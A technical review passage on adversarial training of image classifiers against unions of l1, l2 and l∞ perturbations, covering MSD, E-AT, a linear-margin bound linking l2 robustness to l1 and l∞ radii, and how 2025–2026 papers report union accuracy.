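A network's accuracy against a union of norms can't exceed its accuracy in the weakest one. In Croce and Hein's later tests, the CIFAR-10 MSD network scored just below 47.0% in l1 alone, so the union figure of 47.0% was probably slightly too high. The "avg" network did about equally well in l1, so MSD's advantage over it must come from l∞ or l2.

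It isn't clear why MSD works. If each separate attack found the worst perturbation in its own ball, the "max" strategy would already be optimal, so MSD can only help by searching better. Yet Tran and colleagues report that using MSD to attack trained networks doesn't lower robust accuracy much. The benefit may come from more balanced training rather than stronger perturbations.

Their own attack picks a norm separately for each pixel. It lowered the accuracy of the three ImageNet networks to 53.5%, 39.4% and 31.7%, below all the single-norm results. But it gives each group of pixels the full radius of its norm, so the combined perturbation can lie outside all three balls. These figures therefore don't show that accuracy against the union was overstated.

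### Leaving out the middle norm

Tramèr and Boneh studied a fairer mixture, in which the attacker uses a fraction β of one radius and 1 − β of the other. Against a linear classifier, a mixture of l_p attacks is no stronger than the better of the two attacks alone, because its damage is a weighted average of theirs. Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly. But mixing l∞ noise with rotations made a stronger attack than either alone.

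The linear case also suggests a way to save computation. Suppose a linear classifier with weights w has margin M and withstands l1 perturbations of radius ε₁ and l∞ perturbations of radius ε∞. Then ε₁‖w‖∞ < M and ε∞‖w‖₁ < M. Since ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖∞‖w‖₁, it follows that

√(ε₁ε∞) · ‖w‖₂ < M,

so the classifier also withstands every l2 perturbation of length up to √(ε₁ε∞). For the CIFAR-10 radii of 12 and 0.03, that length is 0.6, more than the 0.5 that Maini and colleagues required. Their MNIST radii give only 1.73, short of 2.0.

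Extreme-norm Adversarial Training (E-AT) trains on only l1 and l∞ attacks, relying on them to protect against l2 attacks too. Dropping l2 saves one attack in three, and using only one of the two remaining norms for each batch takes no more computation than single-norm training. The l2 protection isn't guaranteed for a deep network, but adversarial training makes it more likely by making the network more nearly linear around each image.

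### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Generalist++* (2025) compares E-AT, MSD and a later method called RAMP, but its "union" score is the average of l∞ and l2 accuracy. A network with 50% accuracy in l∞ and 70% in l2 would score 60%, although its accuracy against the true union is at most 50%. These scores therefore can't be compared directly with Maini and colleagues' results.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures conflicts among 21 attacks, starting from an l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network. Training on l_p attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks (changes such as rotation or a shift in colour), while training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce l_p robustness. The gains and losses over all pairs added up to −0.355, so training on one attack reduced robustness more than it improved it overall. Every run started from an l∞-robust network,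 which had more l_p robustness to lose than to gain, so a different starting point might change the total.

*S2O* (2026) makes the most recent claim to the best CIFAR-10 accuracy against the true union of l∞, l2 and l1 attacks. It adds a penalty based on the statistics of the weights to an earlier multi-norm method by Jiang and Singh, and tests a ResNet-18 with AutoAttack in each norm. The claim covers two sets of l∞, l2 and l1 radii, (2/255, 0.5, 12) and (8/255, 1.5, 12). Neither matches Maini and colleagues' setting, because the first has an l∞ radius about a quarter of theirs and the second has triple their l2 radius. In both sets, the l2 radius also exceeds √(ε₁ε∞), which is 0.31 for the first and 0.61 for the second, so robustness in l1 and l∞ would not be enough to make even a linear classifier safe in l2.
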